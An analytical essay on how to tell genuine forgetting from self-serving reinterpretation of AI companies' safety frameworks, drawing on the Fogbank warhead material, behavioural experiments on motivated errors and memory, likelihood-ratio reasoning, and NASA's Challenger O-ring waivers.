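# Telling genuine institutional forgetting from motivated reinterpretation of AI safety rules

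## The two explanations and the evidence that could separate them

Companies that develop advanced AI systems publish safety rules for themselves, and disputes arise when a company appears to have broken one. Critics say that the rule, as they read it, should have held back a product. The company answers that the wording was ambiguous and that it had always intended the less demanding reading. OpenAI gave this kind of answer about its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

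Such an answer may be true. It may also come from people who know it is false, people who have convinced themselves of it, or people who joined after the rule's drafters left and don't know what the rule was for. All of them would issue much the same press statement, but the remedies differ. Better records would help a company that has forgotten, while a company that reinterprets its rules whenever they become burdensome needs someone outside it to interpret them.

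### Who writes and interprets a safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had two capability levels, High and Critical, since April 2025. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The RSP sorts safeguards into numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASL). A provision is a single rule or commitment in a framework.

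The developer writes the framework, its staff judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and it amends the text when it sees fit. With a statute, a legislature writes the text, courts interpret it, and records of the legislature's debates usually survive for anyone who wants to know what a clause was for. A developer may publish a list of what changed between versions, but that list may leave out why the drafters chose the original wording.

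California has made part of this arrangement binding through SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law requires major AI companies to publish and follow frameworks for preventing catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, and Nolan puts the possible penalties in the millions of dollars. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, calls the law a very low floor, because a company may adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it. A company that amends a provision before acting is therefore in a different legal position from one that acts first and then explains what the provision meant.

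The reason for a provision is easier to lose than its wording. Suppose a framework requires a developer to repeat its safety tests every six months. The drafters may have chosen six months because new models then arrived at about that pace, because outside testers needed that long to prepare, or because one team wanted three months and another wanted a year. If models begin to arrive every six weeks, the right response depends on which reason applied. If it was the pace of releases, the tests should become more frequent. If it was the testers' preparation time, they should not. If the number was a compromise, the reason doesn't settle the question. Once the drafters leave, their successors still have the number but must guess why it was chosen.

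### The rival explanations

Genuine forgetting means that the people applying a provision no longer know its purpose, and that they did not lose this knowledge for their own convenience. They take the words at face value or guess at a sensible purpose. Their reading may be looser, meaning that the provision requires less than people earlier thought it did, but a good-faith guess could also be stricter.

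Motivated reinterpretation is adopting a looser reading of a rule, knowingly or not, because one wants its result. It takes three forms, which leave different evidence. In knowing pretence, people understand what the provision was meant to require but claim it means something else, so a private message or discarded draft may reveal the difference. In sincere but biased reasoning, people come to believe the reading that suits them. For example, a manager who hopes to launch on Tuesday accepts the first argument for the looser reading but asks for proof of the stricter one. His emails will show honest conviction, so the lack of an incriminating document does little to clear a company of motivated reinterpretation in general. In wilful ignorance, people avoid an easy inquiry because the answer might be unwelcome, for example by not asking the provision's drafter what it meant even though she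 still works in the same building.

Two other explanations involve neither forgetting nor motivated reinterpretation. First, a company may openly change its mind, conceding that the old provision required more, arguing that the requirement was mistaken or out of date, and amending the text. Commercial interest may well have prompted the change, and critics may think it reckless, but the company has made no false claim about the past. Second, the text may have been unclear from the start. Committees often settle on wording that each side can read its own way, which leaves no original meaning to forget. But unclear wording also makes motivated reinterpretation easier, so showing that a sentence is ambiguous does not explain why the company chose its reading, or why it did so at that moment.

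An organisation's motives can also influence what it genuinely forgets. No organisation keeps all its knowledge, and somebody decides, often without noticing, which files to maintain, which departing employees to interview and which teams to leave short of staff. Suppose the engineer who knows why a provision requires a certain test is leaving, and her manager spends their one free hour together on the software the next product depends on. Two years later, a colleague honestly reads the provision loosely because nobody can tell him otherwise. The forgetting is real, but it is still convenient for the company, since commercial pressure determined what knowledge it kept.

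In a case like that, it is more useful to compare what the organisation kept with what it lost than to question the colleague about his sincerity, which won't settle the matter. A company that has lost the reasons for its provisions across the board, including provisions that don't burden it, has probably just been careless. If it can explain everything except the provisions that slow it down, commercial interest probably determined which reasons were lost. Nearly every organisation saves time and money by neglecting to write things down, so the forgetting counts as convenient in the relevant sense only if somebody also stood to gain from the ignorance itself.

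### Fogbank, a case of genuine loss

In one case from the US nuclear weapons programme, the people who forgot had every reason to want to remember. Fogbank is the code name for a classified material in the W76 warhead, which the US Navy carries on its Trident II submarine missiles. According to *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, outside experts have largely concluded that the material is an aerogel and sits between the weapon's two stages. An aerogel is an ultralight solid made by replacing the liquid in a gel with gas.

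In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed new Fogbank, but it no longer knew how to make the material. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the knowledge was lost because the agency had kept few records of the process when it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff with expertise in production had since retired or left. The factory was also gone, apart from a pilot plant that could make small quantities for testing.

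NNSA recognised the danger at the outset and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. The factory opened about a year late. The pilot plant ran until 2003, when NNSA moved the money to warhead programmes that then had higher priority, and resumed in 2004 with less work than planned. NNSA dropped the substitute early on, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests and partly because NNSA was confident it could make Fogbank again. GAO pointed out that NNSA had itself warned, in its review of an earlier refurbishment, that past success is often no guarantee of being able to repeat it.

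In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with its final batches. A crash effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million: $22 million for the production problems, $23 million for developing the substitute after all, and $24 million for keeping an assembly plant in Texas staffed while it had no assembly work.

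Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is responsible for the design of the warhead's nuclear components, explained the fault in a 2009 account in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, which TWZ quotes and summarises. Most of the original personnel were unavailable, so staff had reconstructed the process from historical records. In a modern factory they produced a purer Fogbank, which did not work because it lacked an essential impurity that the old process had left behind. The original producers had never documented or controlled that impurity because they had not known that they depended on it. Engineers had to revise the process to put it back.

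Better archives alone would not have prevented this, since no one had ever written the reason down. Safety provisions can also serve functions that no one recorded. A waiting period that drafters adopted so that testers could finish their work may also be the only time when a worried employee can object. A successor who looks up the stated purpose, finds that testing now takes a day, and deletes the waiting period has made an honest mistake.

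Nobody benefited from not knowing how to make Fogbank. NNSA wanted the material, and the Navy wanted the warheads and had to replace ageing parts in its existing ones while it waited. A company under criticism may find it useful to say it forgot, but NNSA found the idea embarrassing and did not offer it as an excuse. In its public questions and answers from August 2009, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency insisted that it "did not lose the recipe for Fogbank or forget how to produce it", although it conceded that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work.

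Some officials did gain an argument from the loss of Fogbank. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, a post by a group that campaigns for disarmament, recalls that people used the loss to argue for an entirely new generation of warheads. The post does not allege that anyone let the knowledge lapse for that purpose, and Congress stopped funding the new warhead in 2008. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read the GAO findings as proof of mismanagement, not missing expertise. That reading goes too far, because GAO reported both, but it does mean that the $69 million reflects poor management as well as lost knowledge. GAO noted that the late opening of the factory matched the delay to the warhead almost exactly.

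The pilot plant belongs with the mixed case. Pressure from other programmes determined which knowledge the agency tried to recover, and the danger of losing such knowledge was publicly known. The Los Angeles Times (1995) had described weapons scientists in New Mexico and California recording bomb-making know-how for an archive because they feared it would be lost. Even so, the agency's neglect of Fogbank counts as genuine forgetting because it harmed the agency's own programme.

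### Kinds of evidence

Records made at the time of a decision, before anyone had to defend it, are the best evidence where they exist. They include drafts of the provision, comments on the drafts, minutes, and messages from the week of the release. They can show what the drafters wanted and whether the people who later applied the provision knew it. Companies rarely publish these records, so they tend to surface only through a court, a regulator or a departing employee. Missing records are much harder to interpret. NNSA had few records of Fogbank because nobody had bothered to keep them, whereas an organisation that expects a lawsuit may have few because its staff have learned to discuss sensitive matters by phone.

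Timing is often the only evidence that outsiders have. To judge it, they need to know whether the looser reading appeared just when a product needed it, and how often that would happen anyway. People tend to skip the second question. The same GAO audit shows why it matters, in its account of another weapon, the B61 bomb. NNSA was testing the bomb against a military requirement from the 1960s and could not manufacture a material that would satisfy it. At NNSA's request, the US Strategic Command, which sets such requirements, reviewed its needs, and the requirement changed in March 2006. NNSA began producing refurbished bombs in June. The old requirement covered conditions in which the military no longer used the bomb, but the dates alone would suggest that it was changed to meet a schedule. GAO complained that the review should have taken place in 2001 or 2002. People often look into the purpose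 of an old rule only when it gets in their way, so even an honest correction is likely to come at a suspicious time.

The direction test checks whether an organisation resolves unclear provisions in its own favour more often than honest error would predict. Confused people should sometimes choose the more burdensome reading. NNSA did so while building the Fogbank factory. The agency and its contractor disagreed about which safety guidelines applied and how to interpret them, and at a late stage NNSA told the contractor to follow the more conservative ones. This meant installing equipment that could withstand earthquakes and severe weather, on a schedule with no slack. Such examples are harder to find at AI companies, because critics publicise loose readings while strict ones get little publicity. Any list of disputes that outsiders compile will therefore over-represent readings that favoured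 the company, even if the company is even-handed. A fair test would need a list of all the unclear provisions, including those that caused no controversy.

Another kind of evidence is how hard people tried to find the original reason, judged against how difficult it would have been to inquire. Failure to inquire proves little if the drafters have died and the files are gone, but wilful ignorance is a leading explanation if one of them would have answered an email the same afternoon. An inquiry can also be lopsided. Someone may search diligently until they find a document that supports the looser reading and then stop, which can look like a genuine effort to find the reason. Laboratory studies of memory suggest that recall can be lopsided in a similar way, with inconvenient facts fading sooner.

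An organisation's conduct after someone supplies a rule's missing reason is informative, because ignorance can no longer explain it. Suppose a former employee explains publicly what a provision was for. If people had truly forgotten, one would expect them to return to the stricter reading, or to argue openly that the reason no longer holds and amend the text. Holding on to the looser reading on some new ground fits motivated reinterpretation better. The inference has limits, since the former employee may be wrong, and organisations are slow to correct even mistakes they admit. NNSA generally agreed with the auditors' recommendations on the weapons programme, but GAO later recorded that the agency had carried out four of the six addressed to it. One of the two left undone called for realistic schedules. Partial repair is thus compatible with honest error, and whether the organisation accepts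 the reason at all is better evidence of which explanation is right.

The last piece of evidence is whether the company's stated reasons change. A company might first call a provision ambiguous, then say that the model did not meet its conditions, then say that other safeguards achieved the same end. If the reasons keep changing but the conclusion doesn't, the company probably reached the conclusion first. However, lawyers routinely offer several defences at once, and an honest company may find a better argument on a second look. A reason that contradicts an earlier one is more suspicious. For example, a company cannot consistently claim both that it never noticed the stricter reading and that it considered and rejected that reading.

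### How much a piece of evidence should count

The likelihood ratio gives a way of weighing all this. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under the other:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if motivated reinterpretation) ÷ P(evidence if genuine forgetting)

The updated odds are the odds that seemed reasonable before the evidence arrived, multiplied by the ratio. A ratio above one favours motivated reinterpretation, and a ratio below one favours forgetting.

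Timing can help separate the two explanations, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a company releases one product a year and announces a looser reading of a safety rule in the month before a release. Assume that nine in ten motivated readings appear in that month, because the approaching release prompts them, and that honest readings appear at random, so only one in twelve does. The timing is then about 11 times as likely if the reading is motivated (0.9 divided by 1/12). An observer who began with even odds should now put the chance of motivated reinterpretation at roughly 92 per cent.

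If the same company releases a product every other month, half of all months come just before a release, so an honest reading would fall in one of them half the time. The ratio drops to 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8, and the same observer moves only from 50 to about 64 per cent. The B61 episode suggests a further correction. If staff seldom open the framework except when a release is near, perhaps nine in ten honest readings will also come just before a release. The ratio is then one, and the observer stays at 50 per cent.

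Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations can't help decide between them, however striking it looks. Much of the public evidence is of this type. A company will say that a provision's wording was ambiguous whether it has forgotten what the provision meant or is only pretending to have forgotten. Organisations' statements about their own memory are generally weak evidence. An embarrassed NNSA would have denied losing the recipe whether or not it had lost it. Stronger evidence would be a note from the drafting period that spells out the stricter reading, together with proof that the people who later adopted the looser one had read the note. This would be very unlikely under genuine forgetting, and one such find could outweigh a long list of suspicious dates.

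Likelihood ratios from several pieces of evidence can be multiplied together only if the pieces are independent under each explanation. Three provisions given new readings in the week of one launch share a cause, the launch, so multiplying a ratio for each would count the same coincidence three times.

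## Experiments on convenient mistakes and convenient memory

An observer learns little from a mistake that benefits a company unless she knows how often people with nothing to gain make the same mistake. In a real dispute she usually has to guess that rate, but economists and psychologists can measure it by giving two groups the same task and letting only one profit from mistakes.

### Mistakes in simple sums

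Exley and Kessler (2019), in *Motivated Errors*, used arithmetic that almost anyone could do. They ran three sets of experiments with more than 4,200 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the main version of the first set, 198 participants each made 48 choices between a donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, a children's charity, and a fixed sum for themselves. The donation was split into four or five amounts, which participants had to uncover one at a time. Some donations came in two forms with the same total, one with an extra amount of zero, so a person who accepts 55 + 55 + 55 + 55 cents for the charity has no reason to refuse 55 + 55 + 55 + 55 + 0.

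Many did refuse. Participants chose the donation 58 per cent of the time without the extra zero, and adding the zero lowered that share by 6 percentage points. Adding a nonzero fifth amount, which raised the donation by a third on average, increased the share by only about 10 points.

Exley and Kessler tested whether a mental shortcut could explain these results. People might, for example, judge a donation by its average amount, which falls when a zero is added to the list. Another 199 people saw the same donations, but their alternative was 150 cents for the same charity. With no money of their own at stake, they ignored the zero, as did a group who chose only between sums for themselves. To make the main group's choices equally close, the researchers had first asked each person how much money for themselves they valued as highly as a 150-cent donation, then offered that amount as the alternative.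 A further 100 people, paid to add up the amounts accurately, got at least 98 per cent of the sums right with or without the zero.

The mistake was hard to remove, and practice didn't help. In a version that let participants skip some of the amounts, the zero still put them off in decisions where they had chosen to see every amount. The charity lost 3 points even when the screen displayed the total. The effect lost statistical significance only when participants had to type in the correct total before choosing, and Exley and Kessler count this as eliminating it. But the estimate was still a drop of 2 points, in a group of only 168 people, so the evidence is weak that this remedy works better than displaying the total.

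The other experiments used different sources of confusion. In the second set, with 1,596 participants, each amount went to a different state chapter of the charity, and the extra zero stood only for a chapter that would receive nothing. In the third set, 1,505 people each made one main choice about a 200-cent donation, and some of them saw the donation described in a roundabout way. A further experiment tested correlation neglect, the tendency to treat overlapping pieces of information as if they were independent. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often participants chose the donation.

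| Change in how the donation was described | Alternative was money for the participant | Alternative was money for the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Extra zero in the sum | −6 | +1 |
| Naming a chapter that receives nothing | −9 | −4 |
| "The smaller of 400 cents and 200 cents" | −11 | 0 |
| "400 − 200 cents" | −10 | +1 |
| "50 + 50 + 50 + 50 + 0 cents" | −20 | −5 |
| Overlapping information about the amount | −30 | −68 |

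In the first five rows, self-interest either created a mistake or enlarged one that people already made. In the last row, overlapping information produced the largest drop among people with their own money at stake, but it confused disinterested people even more, so the researchers could not conclude that anyone had used it as an excuse. The same comparison would be similarly inconclusive for a safety provision so badly drafted that readers with no stake in it usually get it wrong.

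Later work qualifies these findings without overturning them. In the 2022 version of their paper, with 5,432 subjects, Exley and Kessler report that selfish motives can either worsen or reduce errors of correlation neglect and of anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number, such as the 400 in the table). Bolte and Fan found that people may overlook the overlap between pieces of welcome news more than between pieces of unwelcome news, but this difference disappeared when the news had no bearing on their self-image. The effect was too small to significantly change people's beliefs about their own IQ test scores. The *American Economic Review* published the Exley and Kessler paper in 2024. In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024) reproduced every result from the original data and code. However, they complained that essential data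 on individual participants were missing, so they could not thoroughly check whether other reasonable analyses would give the same answer.

The design shows that self-interest caused the errors, but it cannot show whether participants were knowingly pretending or sincerely reasoning in a biased way. Exley and Kessler suspect that some knew what they were doing, since the mistakes persisted when people paid full attention, and that these participants wanted to look confused to anyone who might examine their choices.

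### Memory for unwelcome facts

Disputes about safety rules usually depend more on memory than on arithmetic, because a company has to say what it meant when it wrote a provision. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments in which 3,190 people decided how much money to give to anonymous strangers and later tried to recall the amounts. They tended to remember giving more than they had, even when the researchers rewarded accurate recall. The error occurred mainly in people who had given less than they themselves considered fair, whether their standard was high or low.

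In two of the experiments, the researchers also removed the motive to misremember by sometimes instructing people to be less generous. Selfish participants then tended to recall exactly how much they had given, Dean reports in *How Can Selfish People Live With Themselves?*. They could evidently remember a small gift when someone else was responsible for it. Molly Crockett, one of the researchers, stressed in Neuroscience News' *Memory misfires help selfish maintain their self-image* that most participants behaved generously and remembered accurately. She also cautioned that the results, which came from Switzerland and the United States, might not hold in other cultures.

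Convenient forgetting may take time to set in. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) describes an experiment that the economist Florian Zimmermann published in 2020, in which people received feedback on a test of cognitive ability. They remembered the feedback accurately right afterwards, so they had understood the bad news, but their memories were biased a month later. A manager's account of a provision in the week she applied it may therefore deserve more trust than her account a year later, even if she is equally honest both times. This is another reason to prefer records made at the time.

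Huffman and colleagues studied the question among about 230 managers at a chain of food and beverage stores, each running a separate store with roughly 14 employees. Every quarter the company ranked the managers by profits, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's evaluation, and paid bonuses based on the ranking. The median bonus was about 22 per cent of a quarter's base salary. Each manager also received a table showing the complete ranking. In late 2015 the researchers asked managers to predict their next result and to recall their second-quarter result, which they had received about two months earlier.

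The best performers recalled their results quite accurately. Managers below the very top made substantial errors, mostly remembering a better result than they had achieved. Managers with flattering memories were also the most likely to overestimate their next quarter's result. Compared with a forecast based on their past rankings, 48 per cent of managers were overconfident and 21 per cent were underconfident. Long experience of the ranking did not eliminate overconfidence.

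The company had sent every manager the figures, and nobody had hidden or lost them. The managers had a financial stake in the figures, but many still remembered a flattering version. An organisation can therefore have perfect records and staff who honestly misdescribe them.

The evidence about motive is weaker than in the laboratory, because Huffman and colleagues could not assign some managers a result that didn't matter to them. They concede that ordinary errors of reasoning may also play a part, for example if managers start out overconfident and underestimate how much they can learn from each ranking. The company also held parties for highly ranked managers, which may have made their results easier to remember. That would explain why the best performers were accurate, but not why the others erred upwards more than downwards.

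### Unclear risks and unasked questions

In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published an experiment on people who prefer not to know. *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the original and reports a replication. In the baseline version, participants chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for someone else, or $5 for each. Only 27 per cent took the $6.

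In the other version, participants knew that one option would give them $6 and the other $5, but not what the other person would receive. The amounts might be the same as in the baseline, or they might be reversed, so that the $6 option was better for both. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button. When the amounts were the same as in the baseline, 63 per cent took the $6. In the repeat, where the recipient was a children's hospital, 17 per cent took the $6 in the baseline and 55 per cent in this version. In both experiments, more than a third of people seem to have been willing to give up a dollar if they were told that it mattered, but not to find out whether it did. Some of them may just not have bothered to click, since the design doesn't distinguish avoidance from indifference, but that wouldn't make their choice an honest mistake.

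Unlike the others, this experiment varied only the opportunity to remain ignorant. The selfish option paid the participant the same extra dollar in both versions. The result suggests that people with the same motive will behave worse when they can leave a question unanswered. The closest parallel at an AI company is choosing not to find out what a provision was for.

Unclear risks can give people a similar excuse. Exley and Kessler cite a 2010 study by Emily Haisley and Weber as evidence that people use their attitude to ambiguity, meaning risks whose odds nobody has stated, to justify choices that would otherwise look selfish. They also list it among the experiments in which such choices became rarer once people received information that settled some of the uncertainty. Safety frameworks are vulnerable to this problem because evaluators can seldom put a number on the chance that a model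 will cause a disaster. An evaluator who would normally be suspicious of unknown odds may find them reassuring when a release depends on that judgment.

People can also bend their beliefs about other people's conduct to suit their own interests. In a game that Rafael Di Tella and colleagues published in 2015, a participant could take tokens from a partner, who might have accepted a side payment that lowered the value of everyone's tokens. Some participants could take up to eight tokens and others only two. The partner did not know which limit applied, so it could not affect his behaviour. Yet participants who could take eight were 32.5 percentage points more likely to believe that their partner had taken the payment, even though the researchers rewarded correct guesses.

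### Removing the motive

The experiments on arithmetic, memory and tokens all test for self-interest by removing the motive for a mistake. The researcher keeps the rule and its difficulty the same, varies who benefits from a mistake, and checks whether the error changes. If people with nothing to gain err just as often and in the same direction, the task is confusing and the error isn't evidence of bias. If the error shrinks or disappears when nobody benefits from it, self-interest caused at least part of it.

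The test reveals bias in a group of decisions but seldom in a single one. In Exley and Kessler's first experiment, 50 per cent of participants with their own money at stake accepted a donation at least once but refused the same donation with a zero added. So did 26 per cent of those choosing only between donations. If self-interest only adds mistakes, about 26 of the 50 in every hundred would have made the mistake anyway. Someone who accused one of those 50 of making an excuse would be right about half the time, and her choices would look the same either way. If we count only people who made the mistake on two donations of different sizes, which excludes those who used the zero to break a tie, the figures are 29 and 14 per cent and the odds are much the same.

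Repeated decisions are more informative than a single one, as an invented example shows. Suppose honest staff resolve an unclear provision in their company's favour half the time, and biased staff do so three times in four. A single favourable reading is then only 1.5 times as likely from biased staff as from honest staff, so an observer who began with even odds should put the chance of bias at 60 per cent. Eight favourable readings out of ten are about 6.4 times as likely from biased staff, which would raise the chance of bias to roughly 86 per cent. The calculation assumes that the ten readings are independent, and it depends heavily on the figure of one half for honest staff. If the provisions are drafted so that most disinterested readers would also choose the favourable reading, honest staff could easily produce eight out of ten.

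Outsiders can't run an experiment on a company, but they can sometimes find a substitute for the missing comparison group. One option is to give the provision to qualified readers who have no stake in it and don't know which product depends on it. Another is to look for the same words in a document where the company benefits from the opposite reading. Suppose a framework requires safety tests for every "new model", and a supplier contract gives the company a discount on every "new model". If the company calls an updated system new when claiming the discount but not when scheduling the tests, the difficulty of the phrase doesn't explain the difference. But the phrase may reasonably mean different things in documents with different purposes, so the company should have a chance to explain.

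If staff interpreted the provision before any product depended on it, that interpretation can also serve as a comparison. A looser later interpretation is evidence of motive, unless the company learned something relevant in the meantime. Companies could make such comparisons possible by requiring staff to write down how they interpret a provision before they know which model it will affect.

People can produce these results without lying. Participants in the memory experiments had a financial reason to report what they really remembered, so many probably believed their inflated figures. The inflation vanished when they were not responsible for the small gift, so the belief was also self-serving. The evidence that they were sincere isn't conclusive, because a modest payment may not outweigh the wish to look good in front of a researcher.

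### Replications and the step to organisations

Laboratory findings often shrink when other researchers repeat them. Ahumada and colleagues cite a project that repeated 18 economics experiments from two leading journals and confirmed about two-thirds of them, though the researchers had expected about 90 per cent. Their own replications had mixed results. The experiment on choosing not to know held up well with 213 usable participants, compared with 35 in the original. In the token game, the difference in beliefs about the partner fell from 32.5 to 22.5 percentage points and was only marginally significant. A related effect on beliefs about everyone in the session fell from 15.1 points to a negligible 3.

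The instructions for the repeat of the token game stated explicitly that partners did not know how many tokens a participant could take, while the original instructions had conveyed this only indirectly. Ahumada and colleagues suggest that the clearer wording may have made it harder for participants to act as if they didn't know this. Another team kept the original instructions and reproduced both effects, which gives this explanation some support. If the explanation is right, clear drafting can reduce self-serving beliefs as well as honest confusion.

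They also repeated a 2015 experiment by Exley on risk as an excuse for not giving. People had valued a risky donation 9.8 percentage points lower when the alternative was money for themselves than when it was a certain donation. In the repeat, the gap was 4.7 points. People had also valued gambles for themselves more when the alternative was a certain donation, but this effect fell from 5.3 points to a statistically insignificant 2.1. The researchers had chosen samples large enough to detect effects of the original size 90% of the time, so they could easily have missed smaller ones. The direction of the bias therefore looks more reliable than its size.

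Ahumada and colleagues sorted participants into the selfish, the generous and those who were selfish only when they had an excuse. People who were selfish in one experiment tended to be selfish in the next, but the correlation for excuse-makers was close to zero, possibly because people can offer only so many excuses to the same observer in a short time. If organisations behave similarly, proof that a company bent one provision would be weaker evidence than it seems that it bent the next.

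It is uncertain whether organisations behave similarly. Most of these participants were alone at a screen deciding about small sums, and none of them had to interpret a written rule. In a company, colleagues, lawyers and files can correct one person's error, but colleagues who all want the same launch may make the same mistake and fail to correct one another. People in organisations can also delegate decisions, and Exley and Kessler point to a body of experiments in which people obtained more selfish results by doing so. An executive who asks the product team whether a provision applies may get the convenient answer without deceiving herself.

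The study of store managers is the closest evidence from inside a company, but the managers were remembering their own rankings, not the purpose of a shared rule. Huffman and colleagues found that overconfident managers performed no worse than the others, so poor results would not have pushed the company to correct them. Poor results may be even less likely to make a company correct a misread safety provision. If the disaster it guards against is rare, the company could misread the provision for years and see nothing go wrong.

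## NASA's O-ring and foam rules

Twice during the Space Shuttle programme, NASA flew for years with damage that the original design did not allow for, and each time it eventually lost a crew. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia disintegrated during re-entry on 1 February 2003. After both accidents, investigators obtained internal records that outsiders rarely see. The first readers of the Challenger records thought managers had broken rules to keep to a schedule. A sociologist who spent years on the same archive concluded that the managers had followed the rules.

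### The O-ring joint and its rating

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the Shuttle off the pad. The contractor Morton Thiokol built each one from steel segments, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama oversaw the work. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments, and a layer of putty kept the heat away from them. Engineers expected the pressure at ignition to push the primary ring into the gap and close it. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring behind it would have to seal the gap.

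The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the O-ring problem back to a 1977 test in which Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The designers had expected the metal parts of the joint to press together, but the parts bent apart, which loosened the rings' grip just when they had to seal. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems, but some engineers at Marshall wanted a redesign.

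NASA rated parts by what would happen if they failed. In November 1980 it rated the joint Criticality 1R, meaning that a total failure could destroy the Shuttle but that the joint had a backup. According to the entry, nobody could confirm that the backup would work once the pressure passed about 40 per cent of its maximum. After more tests, Marshall changed the rating to Criticality 1 in December 1982, meaning that there was no backup to rely on. Since a programme rule required backups for most systems, the joint now needed a waiver, and an official at headquarters signed one in March 1983, a week before the next flight.

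Managers kept treating the secondary ring as a backup. Several testified that it would fail only if a joint's parts had the worst possible combination of dimensions, and documents at Thiokol and Marshall continued to give the old rating long after the change. In February 1985 a headquarters review accepted damage to the O-rings partly because of "redundancy", which NASA had officially given up two years earlier. The paperwork gave some support to this reading, convenient as it looks. The revised entry said that the gap might open too far "in some cases", and Thiokol's written case for keeping the joint cited a test in which the secondary ring would have stayed in place. Someone who read those documents in good faith could have concluded that the backup usually worked.

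### The launch constraint and its waivers

Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them, and the readiness review for the next flight did not consider the damage. After two more rings eroded in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted that margin of about 5 per cent and kept flying.

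A flight in April 1985 exceeded the limit. The primary ring in the joint between a booster and its nozzle never sealed, and gas eroded 0.171 inches of it and began to erode the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded in July by placing a launch constraint on the Shuttle, but he waived it for each of the next six flights.

The Rogers Commission considered this a serious failure, but whether it was depends on what a launch constraint meant. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, any open problem with a part this critical counted as a constraint until engineers had resolved it or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy described a lower standard, which required him to show that the latest damage was within past experience and that the earlier tests still justified flying. He would have had great difficulty meeting the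 letter's standard, because four of the six flights came back with eroded rings in a nozzle joint. Each new case of tolerable damage also made the next one easier to accept under his standard.

The letter also implied that erosion in the joints between segments should have been a constraint, since those joints had the same rating. But the report that tracked this erosion listed no constraint, and the failure of one of those joints later destroyed Challenger. When Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why there was no constraint, he said he had not really thought about it, then offered a reason on the spot.

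Mulloy's superiors apparently did not know that he had imposed a constraint, although headquarters had received a detailed briefing on the ring damage in August 1985. Another NASA rule required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but the Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in the briefing documents for any readiness review. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Jesse Moore, who headed the final review, did not know that Mulloy had imposed and waived the constraint. Even if the waivers were legitimate, Marshall still had to report the constraint.

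By the time of Challenger's last flight, the tracking system showed the O-ring problem as closed. Thiokol had asked Marshall to close it in December 1985, although nobody had fixed the joint. The Thiokol engineer who drafted the request told the Commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it", and that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems off the list. Mulloy and a colleague said that they had rejected the request and that clerks had entered the closure by mistake on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. The director of engineering had written to Mulloy in September 1985 that the O-ring problem needed priority attention, so he does not seem to have been trying to hide it.

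### The schedule

NASA had promised Congress and its customers that the Shuttle would make space travel routine and economical, which required frequent flights. In its chapter on schedule pressure, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, that nine flights in 1985 had already strained it, and that it probably could not have flown the 15 planned for 1986. Some contract staff worked 72 hours a week or more. Technicians took 45 of about 300 required parts from other Shuttles to prepare Challenger. NASA held the readiness review for Challenger's last flight while the previous mission was still in orbit, so reviewers could not consider the ring damage that engineers found on that mission's boosters a few days later.

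The Commission questioned under oath everyone who had played a key role in the launch decision and found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch. But it found that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". This establishes a motive for reading safety rules loosely, but the motive was always present. With nine launches a year, or about one every six weeks, any decision about the boosters was bound to fall shortly before a launch. The timing test is therefore almost useless for the 1985 waivers.

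### Vaughan in the archive

The sociologist Diane Vaughan was looking for a case of misconduct by an organisation not run for profit. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the Commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". She expected to find that competition and scarce money had pushed NASA to break its rules, that its structure had given people the opportunity, and that its regulators had failed to stop them. Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, came out in 1996. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) retraces how she came to abandon the theory.

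She counted an action as misconduct only if it broke a rule, so she compared the three most controversial violations that the Commission had alleged with NASA's written procedures. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that all three actions had complied with the rules, and she threw out her hypothesis.

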